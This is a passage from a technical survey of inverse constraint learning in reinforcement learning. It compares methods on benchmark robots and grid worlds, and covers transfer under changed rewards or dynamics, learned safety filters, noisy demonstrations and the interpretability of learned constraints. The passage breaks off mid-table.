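"Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" mainly measures the reward that the agent collects before its first violation and the probability that an episode contains a violation. Other papers define the violation rate differently, so their rates are hard to compare, even for the same robot. For example, an agent that makes one forbidden step in every 1,000-step episode has a violation rate of 100% when measured by episode but 0.1% when measured by time step.

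Baert and colleagues tested their causal-entropy method on this benchmark and on a grid world where the agent sometimes moves to a random neighbouring cell, whatever action it chose. They raised the probability of these random moves and trained each method with 5 seeds. As the randomness grew, their method earned slightly less reward and broke the constraint slightly more often. Both versions of maximum likelihood worked with a little randomness but failed with more, as expected from a model that is exact only for deterministic transitions.

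GAIL-Constraint always earned the highest reward and had the most violations. Baert and colleagues say this supports their claim that inverse reinforcement learning is unsuitable for learning constraints. The claim is too broad for this evidence, because GAIL-Constraint reached the expert's level in LapGridWorld and on two robots in the earlier study.

Two features of the task may have worked against GAIL-Constraint. Every step before the goal gives a reward of −1, and a violation ends the episode during evaluation. An agent that enters a forbidden cell on its fifth step therefore scores −5, while one that reaches the goal safely in 15 steps scores −13. GAIL-Constraint's high reward thus doesn't show that it did the task well.

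A constant penalty per step also makes shortcuts more attractive, assuming that reaching the goal ends an episode. If the discriminator outputs 0.5 for permitted steps, log ζ raises the penalty for each step from 1 to 1.69. Suppose the safe route is six steps longer than a route through one forbidden cell. The discriminator's output for that cell then has to be below about 0.00002 to deter the learner. If the outputs for permitted steps were 1, anything below 0.0025 would be enough. This calculation is not from the paper and ignores discounting, but it shows how the output that cross-entropy training converges to can weaken a constraint that the network has located correctly.

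On the benchmark robots, with 10 seeds each, the ranking depended on the task. All the methods did about equally well on Ant. The causal-entropy method earned more reward with fewer violations on HalfCheetah, Walker and the pendulum. On Swimmer it had the fewest violations, but GAIL-Constraint earned more reward. The causal-entropy method also did much better than the others in the highway task. No agent avoided violations completely there, because some episodes start in a state that already breaks the constraint.

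Some of this advantage comes from a pretraining step unrelated to the choice between a constraint and a discriminator. Baert and colleagues first train part of the cost network to compress and reconstruct the expert's and learner's data. None of the baselines has this step. Without it, their method's reward on Swimmer fell from 257 to 165 and its violation rate rose from 0.002 to 0.22. On the pendulum, the violation rate rose from 0.11 to 0.23.

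They also repeated the transfer from Ant to Point and Ant-Broken, with 10 seeds. Their constraint transferred slightly better than the one from maximum likelihood, and both did far better than GAIL-Constraint. But the variational version of maximum likelihood also transferred badly, so likelihood training does not guarantee a reusable constraint. GAIL-Constraint had no violations in the original experiment, but here it had more violations as well as less reward. Both studies trained the new agents with a multiplier on the learned cost, which put the discriminator at the same disadvantage.

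### Inverse reinforcement learning without a multiplier

Hugessen and colleagues proved that, for a suitable class of costs, the game has the same value without the multiplier. They then tested whether the multiplier is necessary at all, using the benchmark's five robots and its versions of GAIL-Constraint and maximum likelihood.

The basic version of their method clips the cost to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards. The full version makes three changes:

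- A squared penalty on the expert's costs replaces the clipping, along with a leaky ReLU output, which lets positive values through and shrinks negative ones.
- Two critics, which are networks that predict future totals, estimate the nominal reward and the learned cost separately.
- Training periodically resets the last layer of the policy's networks. In the full version, this applies only to the critic for the cost, because the nominal reward never changes.

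Each result covers 5 seeds and 5 million environment steps. Four summary statistics combine the results from the five robots: the mean, the median, the average of the middle half of the results, and the average shortfall from a target score. Each statistic has a 95% confidence interval. The experiments use the benchmark's measures of reward and violations.

The basic version had significantly fewer violations than maximum likelihood on all but one statistic. Its reward also tended to be higher, but not always significantly. Compared with GAIL-Constraint, its reward was about the same and its violation rate was generally lower. The full version had significantly higher reward than maximum likelihood on all four statistics and significantly fewer violations on three. It also outperformed GAIL-Constraint on nearly every statistic for both reward and violations.

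The results for individual robots are less clear. On three of the five robots, at least one version of the new method earned more reward than maximum likelihood, with non-overlapping confidence intervals and a similar violation rate. On the other two, the intervals overlapped for both reward and violation rate. Hugessen and colleagues name the high variance between runs as a priority for future work.

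The methods also use different reinforcement-learning algorithms. Theirs uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data, while the benchmark's methods use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which relies on fresh data. They also ran maximum likelihood with SAC, using six combinations of learning rates, but none worked consistently and performance was worse than with PPO. SAC therefore doesn't improve every method, but it may suit learners without a multiplier better than those with one. The researchers say they cannot conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is strictly better.

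Hugessen and colleagues' results do undermine one argument for the multiplier. Liu and colleagues had found that methods with a multiplier perform better than those without one when demonstrations break the constraint. Hugessen and colleagues repeated the test on HalfCheetah with datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's trajectories contained violations. GAIL-Constraint earned no reward before its first violation on any of the datasets. The full version of the new method, which also has no multiplier, tended to earn more than maximum likelihood, although the difference was significant only at 20%. Both had almost no violations, so neither simply matched its data. A perfect copy of the demonstrations would have broken the constraint in up to 80% of episodes.

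In the ablations, most of the gain came from the squared penalty. Separate critics alone slightly reduced the reward, and resets alone slightly increased violations, though these effects were generally not significant. Combining the two gave a small improvement overall and a larger one on the pendulum and HalfCheetah. The paper suggests that the resets help the cost critic keep up with a changing cost while the other critic keeps what it has learned.

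### What the bounding ablation says about the sign

The comparison between clipping and the squared penalty is the closest existing test of a rule that the network may penalize behavior but not reward it. Hugessen and colleagues wanted to keep the cost positive so that the constraint would be easier to interpret and transfer. However, both versions push the cost to be non-negative, so the comparison doesn't include a version whose cost can freely take either sign. They also measured performance only in the training environment, so they didn't test whether the constraint was easier to interpret or transfer.

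The versions differed mainly in the cost they assigned to the expert's own behaviour. The improvement was largest on Walker. In the standard Walker task, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a positive cost on normal walking gives the learner a reason to fall early. Only the squared penalty discourages such a cost, which would explain the result, although the reward rescaling also changed.

A proper test of the sign would keep the loss, the learner and the reward scaling the same and change only two things:

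| | Cost must be non-negative | Cost may have either sign |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty on the expert's data | similar to the clipped version | no experiment |
| Squared penalty on the expert's data | similar to the leaky ReLU version | no experiment |

Allowing the constraint network to assign rewards as well as costs should make little difference when the penalty is in place. The penalty discourages rewards and costs equally on the expert's behaviour, and the loss already raises the cost of state-action pairs that only the learner visits. Without the penalty, the network could reward the expert's path, as GAIL's discriminator does. Any effect should then be easiest to see in tasks like Walker, where the learner can end an episode early. In HalfCheetah, episodes have a fixed length, so allowing rewards should not affect the best policy.

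## Robustness when the reward, the dynamics or the expert changes

Most of the experiments above tested a learned network in the environment it was trained in, where a prohibition and a large enough penalty have the same effect. Their effects can differ when the reward changes, because a penalty that outweighed the old reward may be too small for the new one.

Yue and colleagues illustrate this with two paths to a goal. In the source environment, where the demonstrations come from, one path earns a reward of 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and the other is safe and earns 1. The expert takes the safe path. A reward correction can explain this choice by subtracting 1 + β at the unsafe state, for any positive β. In the target environment, the unsafe path earns 2 + β and the safe one earns 1 − β. The table gives the totals for β = 0.5.

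| Environment and method | Unsafe path | Safe path | Learner takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, correction of −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | safe path |
| Target, correction of −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | unsafe path |
| Target, hard constraint | not permitted | 0.5 | safe path |

The correction fails because the demonstrations don't determine how large the penalty should be. Any penalty above 1 explains the expert's choice in the source, but the target requires a penalty above 2. A penalty of 10 would work in both, but the demonstrations fit 1.5 equally well, and 1.5 is too small for the target.

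The same happens in the grid used earlier to explain reward advantages, where entering the forbidden cell is worth 4.90 and going around it is worth 2.40. A correction of −3 lowers the value of entering to 1.90. Yue and colleagues then double the reward at the goal and make movement partly random in four cells. After these changes, entering the forbidden cell is worth 6.80 even with the correction, and going around it is worth 4.05.

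### Guarantees for a new reward

Yue and colleagues prove that a hard constraint carries over to part of the new task. They call a state-action pair critical if the action would earn more than the expert's own behaviour, and they assume that at least one pair is critical in both the source and target tasks. They show in Lemma 5.2 that, under a hard constraint, any cost function from the feasible cost set keeps the new policy away from every such pair, because a positive cost with a budget of zero forbids the pair however much reward it now offers.

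The lemma doesn't cover pairs outside the overlap. In the grid, for example, the learned cost doesn't penalize steps into the forbidden cell from the side. If a new task puts a reward inside that cell, the learner can enter from the side and collect it.

The proof also assumes that the cost falls on the state-action pair itself. The feasible cost set only requires a positive cost *advantage*, which an action can have because it leads to a costly state later. If the agent can avoid that state under the target's dynamics, the learned cost no longer forbids the action.

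Theorem 5.3 gives conditions under which a reward correction leads to unsafe behaviour. In the source, the correction keeps the unsafe action's value below those of the alternatives by some margin. If moving to the target raises the unsafe action's value relative to each alternative by more than that margin, the learner takes the unsafe action. The reward, the transitions and the expert's policy can each contribute to this rise. The theorem applies to particular corrections, and one with a large enough margin can still transfer safely.

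With soft constraints, the size of the cost matters again. Yue and colleagues give an example with a true cost of 1 for entering a cell, a budget of 0.8 and a learned cost of 0.85. These numbers omit discounting, which would scale all three equally. Both costs rule out the direct path in the source. In the target, the move into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time, so the direct path has an expected cost of 0.9 under the true cost but 0.765 under the learned one. The learner therefore takes a path that the true constraint rules out.

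A soft cost still has an advantage over a correction, because changing the reward doesn't change any given policy's expected cost. In one grid world with a soft constraint, Yue and colleagues raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The correction was safe at rewards up to 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6, while the learned cost was safe throughout.

A learned cost may need more data than a correction. The upper bound on the number of samples has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)² for a cost, which is about 11 for γ = 0.7 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. The bound for a cost also grows as the smallest nonzero reward advantage shrinks. But comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that a cost needs more samples.

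### Tests of transfer, and the role of the sign

Yue and colleagues compared the correction with the learned cost in four 7-by-7 grid worlds, using three random seeds. The reward at the goal was 1 in each source environment and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the targets. The chance of a random move also rose, from 5% in the source environments to 10% in the targets. The correction reached good, safe behaviour sooner in the source environments, but it produced unsafe policies in the targets. There, the learned cost produced policies whose total cost fell to zero and whose reward approached the expert's.

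These tests compare a fixed penalty with a constraint that the new learner enforces afresh. Multiplying each correction by the same factor as the reward would have restored the balance between the two that worked in the source environment, except for the effect of the extra randomness. The results therefore support prohibiting behaviour or refitting the penalty, but they provide little evidence about the sign of the learned term.

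In the two-path example, the correction of −1.5 is already purely negative. The next table compares it with some alternatives, using the same rewards, but is not from the paper. Each entry gives the total for the unsafe path, then the total for the safe path.

| Learned term | Source | Target | Safe in the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 on the unsafe path | 0.5 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 | no |
| +1.5 on the safe path | 2 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 2 | no |
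| −10 on the unsafe path | −8 and 1 | −7.5 and 0.5 | yes |
| Cost of 1.5 on the unsafe path, λ refitted from 1 to 1.4 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.5 | yes |

A fixed reward for the safe path fails in the same way as a fixed penalty on the unsafe one. Refitting λ solves the problem, but the designer needs a budget for the new task to know when λ is high enough. If the cost is zero on all permitted behaviour, the budget can be zero in every task. Otherwise, the right budget may differ between tasks. Kim and colleagues say that an impossibility result by Lindner and colleagues does not apply to their method because the method scales the constraint separately for each task.

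The only continuous test by Yue and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used the HalfCheetah robot with a forbidden region, again with three seeds. In the target, they multiplied the reward by 1.1 and added random noise to the robot's observations. The reward correction learned faster in the source but failed to prevent violations in the target, where the learned cost did better. The correction came from the basic version of the method by Hugessen and colleagues, which clips its cost to be non-negative. Both learned terms could therefore only penalise, so their sign cannot explain the difference. Because the reward and the observations changed together, the test doesn't show which change caused the failure.

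A constraint that permits only the expert's old path is safe in a new task but often useless. Yue and colleagues therefore also bound the reward that a learner loses by using the learned cost in a new environment. The bound is small if the learned cost works well for the new reward under the old transitions, and if the old and new transitions are similar. It requires the same true constraint in both environments and enough exploration to reach every permitted state. Its constants grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), so it is probably too loose to guarantee that a particular transfer loses little reward.

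Kim and colleagues show that a constraint learned from a single task can be too strict. They built a maze for a simulated ant in which the walls are permeable, but each step through one has a cost of 1. The ten tasks start from one of two corners and end at different cells on the far side. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would block more than half of the tasks. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks, or taking their maximum, didn't help. One network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, and the learners that used it matched the experts' reward and violations. The evaluation used the same ten tasks, so it doesn't measure performance on unseen tasks.

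### What a constraint learns about the dynamics

A change of vehicle or robot raises another problem, because states that are safe for one system may not be safe for another. Suppose a cart is rolling downhill towards a bridge with a lion on it. At high speed, the brakes can't stop the cart in time once it is close to the bridge, so a careful driver also avoids going fast on the last stretch of the slope, even though the lion is only on the bridge.

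Control theory distinguishes the *failure set*, here the bridge, from the *backward reachable tube*, which contains every state from which no choice of controls is guaranteed to avoid failure. The tube includes the failure set, and its size depends on the dynamics, so better brakes make it smaller.

Qadri and colleagues prove that demonstrations cannot distinguish a constraint on the failure set from a constraint on the tube, the set of states from which failure will follow. An expert who never fails must also stay out of the tube, and an expert who stays out of the tube avoids the failure set because it lies inside. The two constraints therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour.

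They then show that exact constraint learning recovers the tube. In one exact round, the optimal classifier assigns an infinite cost to every state the expert never visits. With an entropy bonus, the expert visits every safe state but none in the tube, so the infinite cost falls on exactly the states in the tube. The result depends on the expert covering the whole safe region, which is more realistic when the demonstrations come from many tasks.

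The same reasoning applies to GAIL's discriminator, because on this data D* is zero in exactly the same states. Scobee and Sastry do something similar when they also forbid actions that lead to a state with no permitted actions.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result with a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle while disturbances of up to 0.6 along each axis pushed it sideways and forwards. The agile version could reverse at a speed of 0.9, but the less agile one could reverse at only 0.1, too slowly to resist the disturbances. They trained the constraint network on about 200 combinations of start and goal, and computed the true tube with a numerical solver. The tube was almost the same as the obstacle for the agile car. It was larger for the less agile one, and the learned set grew in a similar way.

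The plots support the theorem, but the accuracy scores are harder to interpret. The text presents them as evidence that the network recovered the tube, but the caption describes them as a comparison with the failure set. If the caption is right, the scores don't directly test whether the network recovered the tube.

### Moving a constraint to another system

Qadri and colleagues reason about how the learned constraint would transfer but did not test this in experiments. If the expert is agile, the learned set is nearly the failure set, and a less agile learner can work out for itself how early to brake. If the expert is less agile than the learner, the constraint also forbids states from which the learner could easily avoid failure. The learner then stays safe but loses reward, or may have no permitted route at all.

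They also claim that a constraint learned from a moderately agile expert makes a less agile learner too cautious. This does not follow from their assumption that the more agile system has the smaller tube. If the less agile learner can avoid failure forever, it can do so from every state along its path. The more agile expert could also avoid failure from those states, so none of them is in the expert's tube. The learned constraint therefore forbids nothing the learner could safely do.

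These results are compatible with Lemma 5.2, which concerns safety and allows a constraint to forbid more than necessary. Any expert's tube contains the failure set. If the tube is learned exactly, a learner that stays out of it is therefore safe under any dynamics, provided the failure set is unchanged and a permitted policy exists. A cost from Yue and colleagues' feasible set doesn't give this guarantee, because it may penalize only the most rewarding path to failure.

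Qadri and colleagues suggest removing the dependence on dynamics by learning constraints from experts with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. If each system can do everything the less agile ones can, the result is the most agile expert's tube, so the other experts add nothing in theory. They could still help in practice by covering different parts of the safe region.

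Learned rewards can also depend on the dynamics, which AIRL's state-only reward tries to avoid. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) bounds the performance that a maximum-causal-entropy learner loses when its transitions differ from the expert's. The bound depends on the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of transition probabilities. The paper also proposes a robust version of the algorithm and reports more stable performance under these mismatches. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that none of the standard models of the expert is robust to wrong assumptions about the transitions or the discount factor. A constraint has no general advantage over a reward here, although an exact tube errs on the side of caution.

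Yue and colleagues mention a constraint-based method by Xu and Liu that learns a policy meant to stay safe across a limited, predefined range of transition dynamics. The method protects against small, anticipated changes, but not against a move to an arbitrary new system.

### Using the tube as a safety filter

The dependence on dynamics helps if the constraint will be used to control the same system. A *control barrier function* assigns a number to each state so that, whenever the number is at least zero, some control can keep it from going negative. A safety filter uses this function to keep the system safe while changing the controller's proposed actions as little as possible. The filter must act before the cart reaches the bridge, so the tube is more useful here than the failure set.

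In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai learn a constraint by comparing the expert with a filtered reference controller. They use the constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe and train a neural barrier function on these labels. The table compares the resulting filter with one trained on true safety labels.

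| System | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, learned labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car with fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels worked nearly as well as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but they did much worse for the quadrotor. Some of that gap came from the shortcut of picking controls from a coarse grid during training. Without this shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3%. Two other methods that learn barrier functions from demonstrations had quadrotor collision rates of about 66% and 75%.

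For the robot that can stop instantly, the constraint also marked open space far from the obstacle as unsafe, because the demonstrations were concentrated near the obstacle. The results depended strongly on the threshold for calling a state unsafe. None of the tests transferred a filter to a system with different dynamics.

### Noisy experts and experts who break the rule

An expert can be suboptimal and still obey the constraint. Kim and colleagues tested this case with an ant robot that had to stay under a speed limit or on one side of a line. They added random noise to every expert action, trained on the resulting demonstrations and repeated each experiment with three seeds. The method didn't recover the constraint exactly, but its policy earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe. This agrees with their theorem, which doesn't require an optimal expert.

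Demonstrations that break the rule are a different problem. Suppose that, of 100 demonstrations in the four-action example, one takes the forbidden action and the other 99 take the permitted actions in the expert's usual proportions. The table shows how often an ideal learner then takes action 1. The calculations follow from the definitions and do not come from the papers.

| Method | Learner takes action 1 |
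|---|---|
| Forbidden set that must permit every demonstration | 64%, or always if it maximises reward exactly |
| True cost, with the budget set to the expert's own cost | at most 1% |
| Maximum likelihood with ζ between 0 and 1 | 1% |
| Exact imitation | 1% |

An imitator repeats the expert's mistake as often as the expert made it. If the forbidden set must permit all demonstrated behaviour, a single violation removes the prohibition on that action, however rarely the expert took it. The nominal reward then gives the learner an incentive to take the action far more often than the expert did. Requiring a cost of exactly zero on the expert's behaviour therefore gives the learner useful freedom when the demonstrations contain no violations, but makes it fragile when they do.

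A likelihood-trained network can instead output a low but nonzero value. In this example, ζ is about 0.006 for action 1 if it is 1 for the other actions, which has the same effect as the penalty of 5.2 that met a budget of 0.01 earlier. Training may not converge to this value if the policy step treats low outputs as prohibitions. Once the learner stops taking action 1, the only remaining evidence about that action is the expert's violation, which raises ζ again.

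Kim and colleagues' single-task method tolerates demonstrations that violate the true constraint, because it sets the budget to the expert's own cost. Their multi-task method sets the budget to zero, so if costs are non-negative, a single violating demonstration is enough to make it discard that constraint.

A softer penalty on the expert's cost avoids this by discouraging costs on demonstrated behaviour in proportion to how often that behaviour occurs, so a rare violation has little influence. This may help explain why Hugessen and colleagues' full method coped with rule-breaking demonstrations in the earlier HalfCheetah test, where a trajectory counted as violating even if it broke the rule in only a few steps.

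Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues address the related problem of having too few demonstrations. At a confidence level of 70%, their method's violation rate fell below 30% on four of five simulated robots, all except the pendulum. On the Walker robot, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. With the level fixed at 80%, increasing the demonstrations from 100 to 300 raised the reward while the violation rate stayed below 20%. A designer can therefore use the method to decide whether to collect more data.

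The method assumes that the demonstrations are optimal and obey the constraint. Its confidence level accounts for uncertainty from limited data, but not for demonstrations that violate these assumptions. If experts regularly break the constraint in the same way, more demonstrations would increase the method's confidence that the behaviour is permitted.

The assumed model of the expert's mistakes also matters. For reward learning, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a model of a perfectly optimal expert isn't robust to any misspecification. A model in which better actions are merely more likely is robust to many kinds, and the maximum-causal-entropy model lies between the two. These theorems don't cover constraints, but they suggest caution about methods that infer a prohibition whenever the expert passes up reward.

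### Irrelevant differences between expert and learner

The discussion so far assumes that the discriminator tells expert from learner by their behaviour. With camera images, it may instead rely on visual details unrelated to the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied this problem with simulated robot arms and 100 human demonstrations per task. Their GAIL agent could learn to lift a block, but not when the scene contained extra objects. The discriminator appeared to use the positions of those objects to identify the demonstrations.

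The problem gets worse as the learner improves. At first, the discriminator can identify the learner by its poor performance. Once the learner performs the task well, only irrelevant differences remain. The discriminator then gives low rewards for good behaviour, and performance can fall again.

Żołna and colleagues directly tested a change in the expert by giving its gripper a different colour. This made block lifting harder for a GAIL agent, even with altered training images and a rule that ended episodes early to limit the number of successful frames. Their own method solved the task and outperformed the expert. It takes frames from the start of each episode, before the agent or the expert has done anything useful, and penalises the discriminator whenever it can tell the agent's frames from the expert's. On the four main tasks, this method reached the expert's level, while ending episodes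 early always did worse on its own.

*SeMAIL* (2023) reports a similar failure with a running robot when the expert's and learner's videos had different backgrounds. One imitation method kept the background in its internal model, and its discriminator scored the learner's behaviour near zero, which left almost no useful training signal. *SeMAIL*'s method separates task-relevant information from the background, and its discriminator gave scores close to 0.5.

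None of the ICRL experiments described so far tests a constraint network in this way, but the network's training signal has the same weakness. If every learner image shows a dark gripper and every expert image shows a light one, the network can fit the data by forbidding dark grippers. Requiring the cost to be non-negative or to be zero on the expert's behaviour doesn't prevent this, because the expert never appears with a dark gripper.

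The consequences would differ, however. Suppose an irrelevant mark identifies every learner sample in the four-action example. GAIL's reward is then zero for all actions, so the learner takes each one 25% of the time. A constraint network gives every action a cost of 1. With a fixed λ, this constant does not affect the choice, so the learner follows only the nominal reward. It still does the task but takes the forbidden action 64% of the time. If λ instead rises to meet a budget near zero, the learner may fail at the task as well, for the same reason as with the binary classifier.

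The constraint experiments have mostly avoided such clues by using simulated states instead of images and giving the expert and learner the same body. Some also restrict the network's inputs. For example, Kim and colleagues used a linear function of the ant's speed or position in their single-task ant experiments. A network with only these inputs cannot respond to the colour of a gripper, but it also cannot learn a rule that depends on anything the designer left out.

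## Interpretability: what can be read from a learned constraint

Designers can rarely test a learned constraint in every new setting, so they may want to read it instead. Gaurav and colleagues, citing Chou and colleagues, write that constraints often represent behaviour more interpretably than a reward function alone. Hugessen and colleagues recommend a strictly positive cost partly because it is easier to interpret. The power-network operators in their example follow unwritten safety rules, and a readable constraint would be the first written version of those rules. But neither paper tests whether people can read a learned constraint more easily than a learned reward.

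The claim combines several properties:

- A cost of zero always means "permitted".
- The other values lie on a bounded scale, so that 0.9 means the same thing everywhere.
- The network's output can be drawn as a map of forbidden states.
- The map shows only the prohibitions, because the task reward is kept separate.

A network can have some of these properties without the others, and only some depend on the rule that the network may never give a reward. The four-action and lion calculations below are elementary algebra and do not come from the papers.

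### What zero means

In the four-action example, AIRL's learned reward does not show whether the expert dislikes the first action or is not allowed to take it. A correct hard constraint shows that the action is forbidden, because it gives that action a cost of 1 and the others a cost of 0.

This zero comes from requiring the cost to be zero on the expert's behaviour, not from the cost's sign. A cost that is strictly positive in the literal sense cannot be zero for any action.

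The sign does help with potential shaping, the ambiguity that AIRL's second network is meant to absorb. Yue and colleagues show that costs have the same ambiguity. If V is any function of the state, adding V(s) − γE[V(s′)] to the cost changes the total cost of every policy by the same amount. If the budget also changes by that amount, the same policies satisfy the constraint. They therefore treat costs that differ only by such a term as equivalent, although their plots may look completely different.

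Suppose in the lion example a walker can leave the junction, follow a path towards the lower bridge, and then either step onto the bridge or turn back. Stepping onto the bridge has a true cost of 1. The table shows this cost and two shaped versions, with γ = 1 and a potential V of −0.5 or −1 on the path.

| Cost function | Junction to path | Path to bridge | Path back to junction |
|---|---|---|---|
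| True cost | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped, V = −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shaped, V = −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Under all three functions, the total cost is 1 for crossing the bridge and 0 for turning back. But the last row seems to place all the danger at the junction and none where the lion is. Both shaped versions need a negative cost to cancel the earlier cost when the walker turns back, so a network limited to non-negative costs cannot produce them.

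With non-negative costs and a budget of zero, each positive entry is a prohibition by itself. With signed costs, a reader has to add up the whole route, because a later entry may cancel an earlier one. Non-negative costs are therefore easier to read, but they do not always identify the forbidden step. If the walker could not turn back, no negative cost would be needed, and a non-negative cost could fall on either the path or the bridge. The path would then belong to the backward reachable tube, and a reader could not tell from behaviour which of the two the rule concerned.

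### What the size of the output means

Gaurav and colleagues use a sigmoid output so that they can also interpret the network's values as "safeness values". Nothing in the loss makes these values accurate probabilities, because the training data do not label state-action pairs as safe or unsafe. A safeness of 0.9 therefore does not imply that about nine in ten such pairs are safe.

Under maximum likelihood, the output ζ depends on an action's reward as well as on how often the expert takes it. In the four-action example, ζ is about 0.006 for the forbidden action if the expert takes it 1% of the time. If the action's reward were 5 instead of 3 and the expert still took it 1% of the time, ζ would be about 0.0008, even though the action would be no more dangerous.

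The scale of the learned cost in a soft constraint also depends on the budget. Multiplying the cost and the budget by the same positive number gives an equivalent constraint, so Gaurav and colleagues fix the budget in advance and learn only the cost. In two grid worlds, they raised the budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99. As they had predicted, the network assigned high costs to more of the grid, although the true rule hadn't changed. A plot of a soft constraint is therefore hard to interpret without its budget.

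Under a hard constraint, the size of a positive cost has no meaning. The true cost was 1 in all four of Yue and colleagues' grid worlds, but the colour scales for the learned costs reach about 15, 6, 12.5 and 2.5. A reader might wrongly conclude that the first grid contains the worst hazards.

Gaurav and colleagues' plots are also harder to interpret because they show the mean output of five networks trained with different random seeds. A value of 0.4 could mean that all five networks gave an intermediate output, or that two marked the state as forbidden and three permitted it. A designer would usually have just one network, whose map may be sharper than the average but less accurate.

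### Maps with few inputs

The most readable constraints in these experiments come from networks with very few inputs. Kim and colleagues restricted the constraint to a linear function of their simulated ant's speed or position. During training, the learned speed limit and boundary line converged to the true ones.

A linear function of speed has a single threshold, and a linear function of two coordinates has a single straight boundary. The designer had therefore chosen the relevant variables and the form of the rule before training, and the method only had to find the numbers. This is useful when a designer knows what kind of rule to expect, but a reward with the same inputs would be just as easy to plot.

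A readable boundary may also be wrong, as it was in Kim and colleagues' test with noisy demonstrations. A reader cannot tell by looking at a straight line that it is in the wrong place.

The highway constraint is a more practical example and takes only the car's speed and its distance from the car in front as inputs. Gaurav and colleagues divide the required distance by the speed and get a gap of roughly 3 to 4 seconds for their own method, which is easy to compare with ordinary driving advice. GAIL-Constraint produced a similar map from the same two inputs, so the map is probably readable more because of those inputs than because of how the network learned.

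The maze experiment used a more flexible function. Kim and colleagues describe the maze constraint as linear in one passage and as a deep network in another, but a single linear function could not represent the walls. To map the constraint, they evaluated the network at points in each grid cell and marked the cell 0 or 1 according to a confidence threshold. The map clearly showed the false walls that a network had learned from one task.

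The researchers could recognise the false walls only because they had built the maze and knew where the real ones were. On a map with only zeros and ones, a false wall looks the same as a real one. Good behaviour would not have revealed the difference either, because with ten tasks the learners matched the experts' reward and violations after a single round, before the full maze had been recovered.

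Gaurav and colleagues make their highway maps easier to check by marking the states that appear in the demonstrations. A high cost on one of these states suggests an error, because the expert's behaviour should be acceptable. A high cost elsewhere is harder to interpret, because it could mark either a real danger or a harmless place like the meadow in the lion example.

More varied demonstrations can reduce this uncertainty. In one of Gaurav and colleagues' grid worlds, the mean squared error of the learned constraint fell from 0.08 to 0.02 when 10% of moves went in a random direction. They attribute this to the agents visiting a wider range of states. When half of the moves were random, the demonstrations became too noisy and the error rose back to 0.08. The learner matched the expert steadily less well as randomness increased, even when the learned constraint became more accurate.

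### Separation from the task reward

If a designer supplies the nominal reward, a reader can inspect it separately from the learned term, whether that term is a constraint or a reward correction. Yue and colleagues plot both kinds of term on the same 7-by-7 grids, and a correction is no harder to plot than a constraint.

The corrections are harder to interpret, though. Their scales begin at about −0.4, and in two of the four grids they extend to about 0.2, so some cells apparently receive a reward. A reader has to work out whether a reward marks something the expert wanted or only offsets a penalty elsewhere. A map of non-negative costs avoids this ambiguity because every nonzero entry discourages the learner.

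A cost function can repeat the task reward even when it is non-negative and kept separate from the reward, as the cost proportional to the reward did in the constraint game. Gaurav and colleagues use the same kind of cost in their convergence proof, although their algorithm will not necessarily learn it. A map of this cost would mark the most rewarding places, including the goal, as the most costly.

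### Constraints written as rules

Maps become impractical when a rule involves many variables. Describing the state of a robot that inserts a peg into a hole may take 22 numbers, and a grid with ten values for each would have 10²² cells. A written rule can be limited to the few variables that matter.

Decision trees are one way to learn such rules. A tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that each compare a variable with a threshold. A one-class tree is fitted only to examples of acceptable behaviour, and the test results that lead to a permitted region form a rule such as "speed below 2 and height above 0.5". Other methods search directly for logical rules that fit the examples. Cho, Jang and Park (2025) note in *ILCL* that early methods of both kinds often produce only simple rules that apply at all times, such as x < 3, or rules tied to particular time steps.

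Their own method learns rules about the order of events, such as "stay away from blue until you have reached green". It writes them in *temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logical statements. Each basic statement compares one state variable with a threshold.

The training game follows the one by Kim and colleagues, with a formula in place of the cost network:

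1. The constraint player looks for the formula that rejects the largest share of the trajectories from all learners so far. A formula scores zero if even one demonstration breaks it.
2. The policy player trains a new learner to maximise the task reward while obeying that formula.

Gradient descent can't search over formulas, so the constraint player uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with many short formulas with blank thresholds, which a numerical optimiser fills in. The algorithm keeps the best formulas and creates new ones by swapping parts between them or by inserting, replacing and deleting operators. A penalty on length favours simple rules.

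The learner also needs memory, because whether it may approach blue depends on whether it has already reached green. Cho and colleagues augment the state with a small automaton that records how much of the formula the learner has satisfied. They spread the cost of breaking the formula evenly over the trajectory's steps and train the policy with a Lagrange multiplier.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on two navigation tasks, a wiping task, and the peg task. The table compares examples of the learned rules with the true ones. To judge the rules separately from the learner's ability to follow them, they took 1,000 trajectories per task that satisfied the learned formula and counted how many broke the true one.

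| Task | True rule | Difference in the learned rule | Broke the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | stay over 0.2 from red, and over 0.25 from blue until within 0.08 of green | thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081 | 1.3% |
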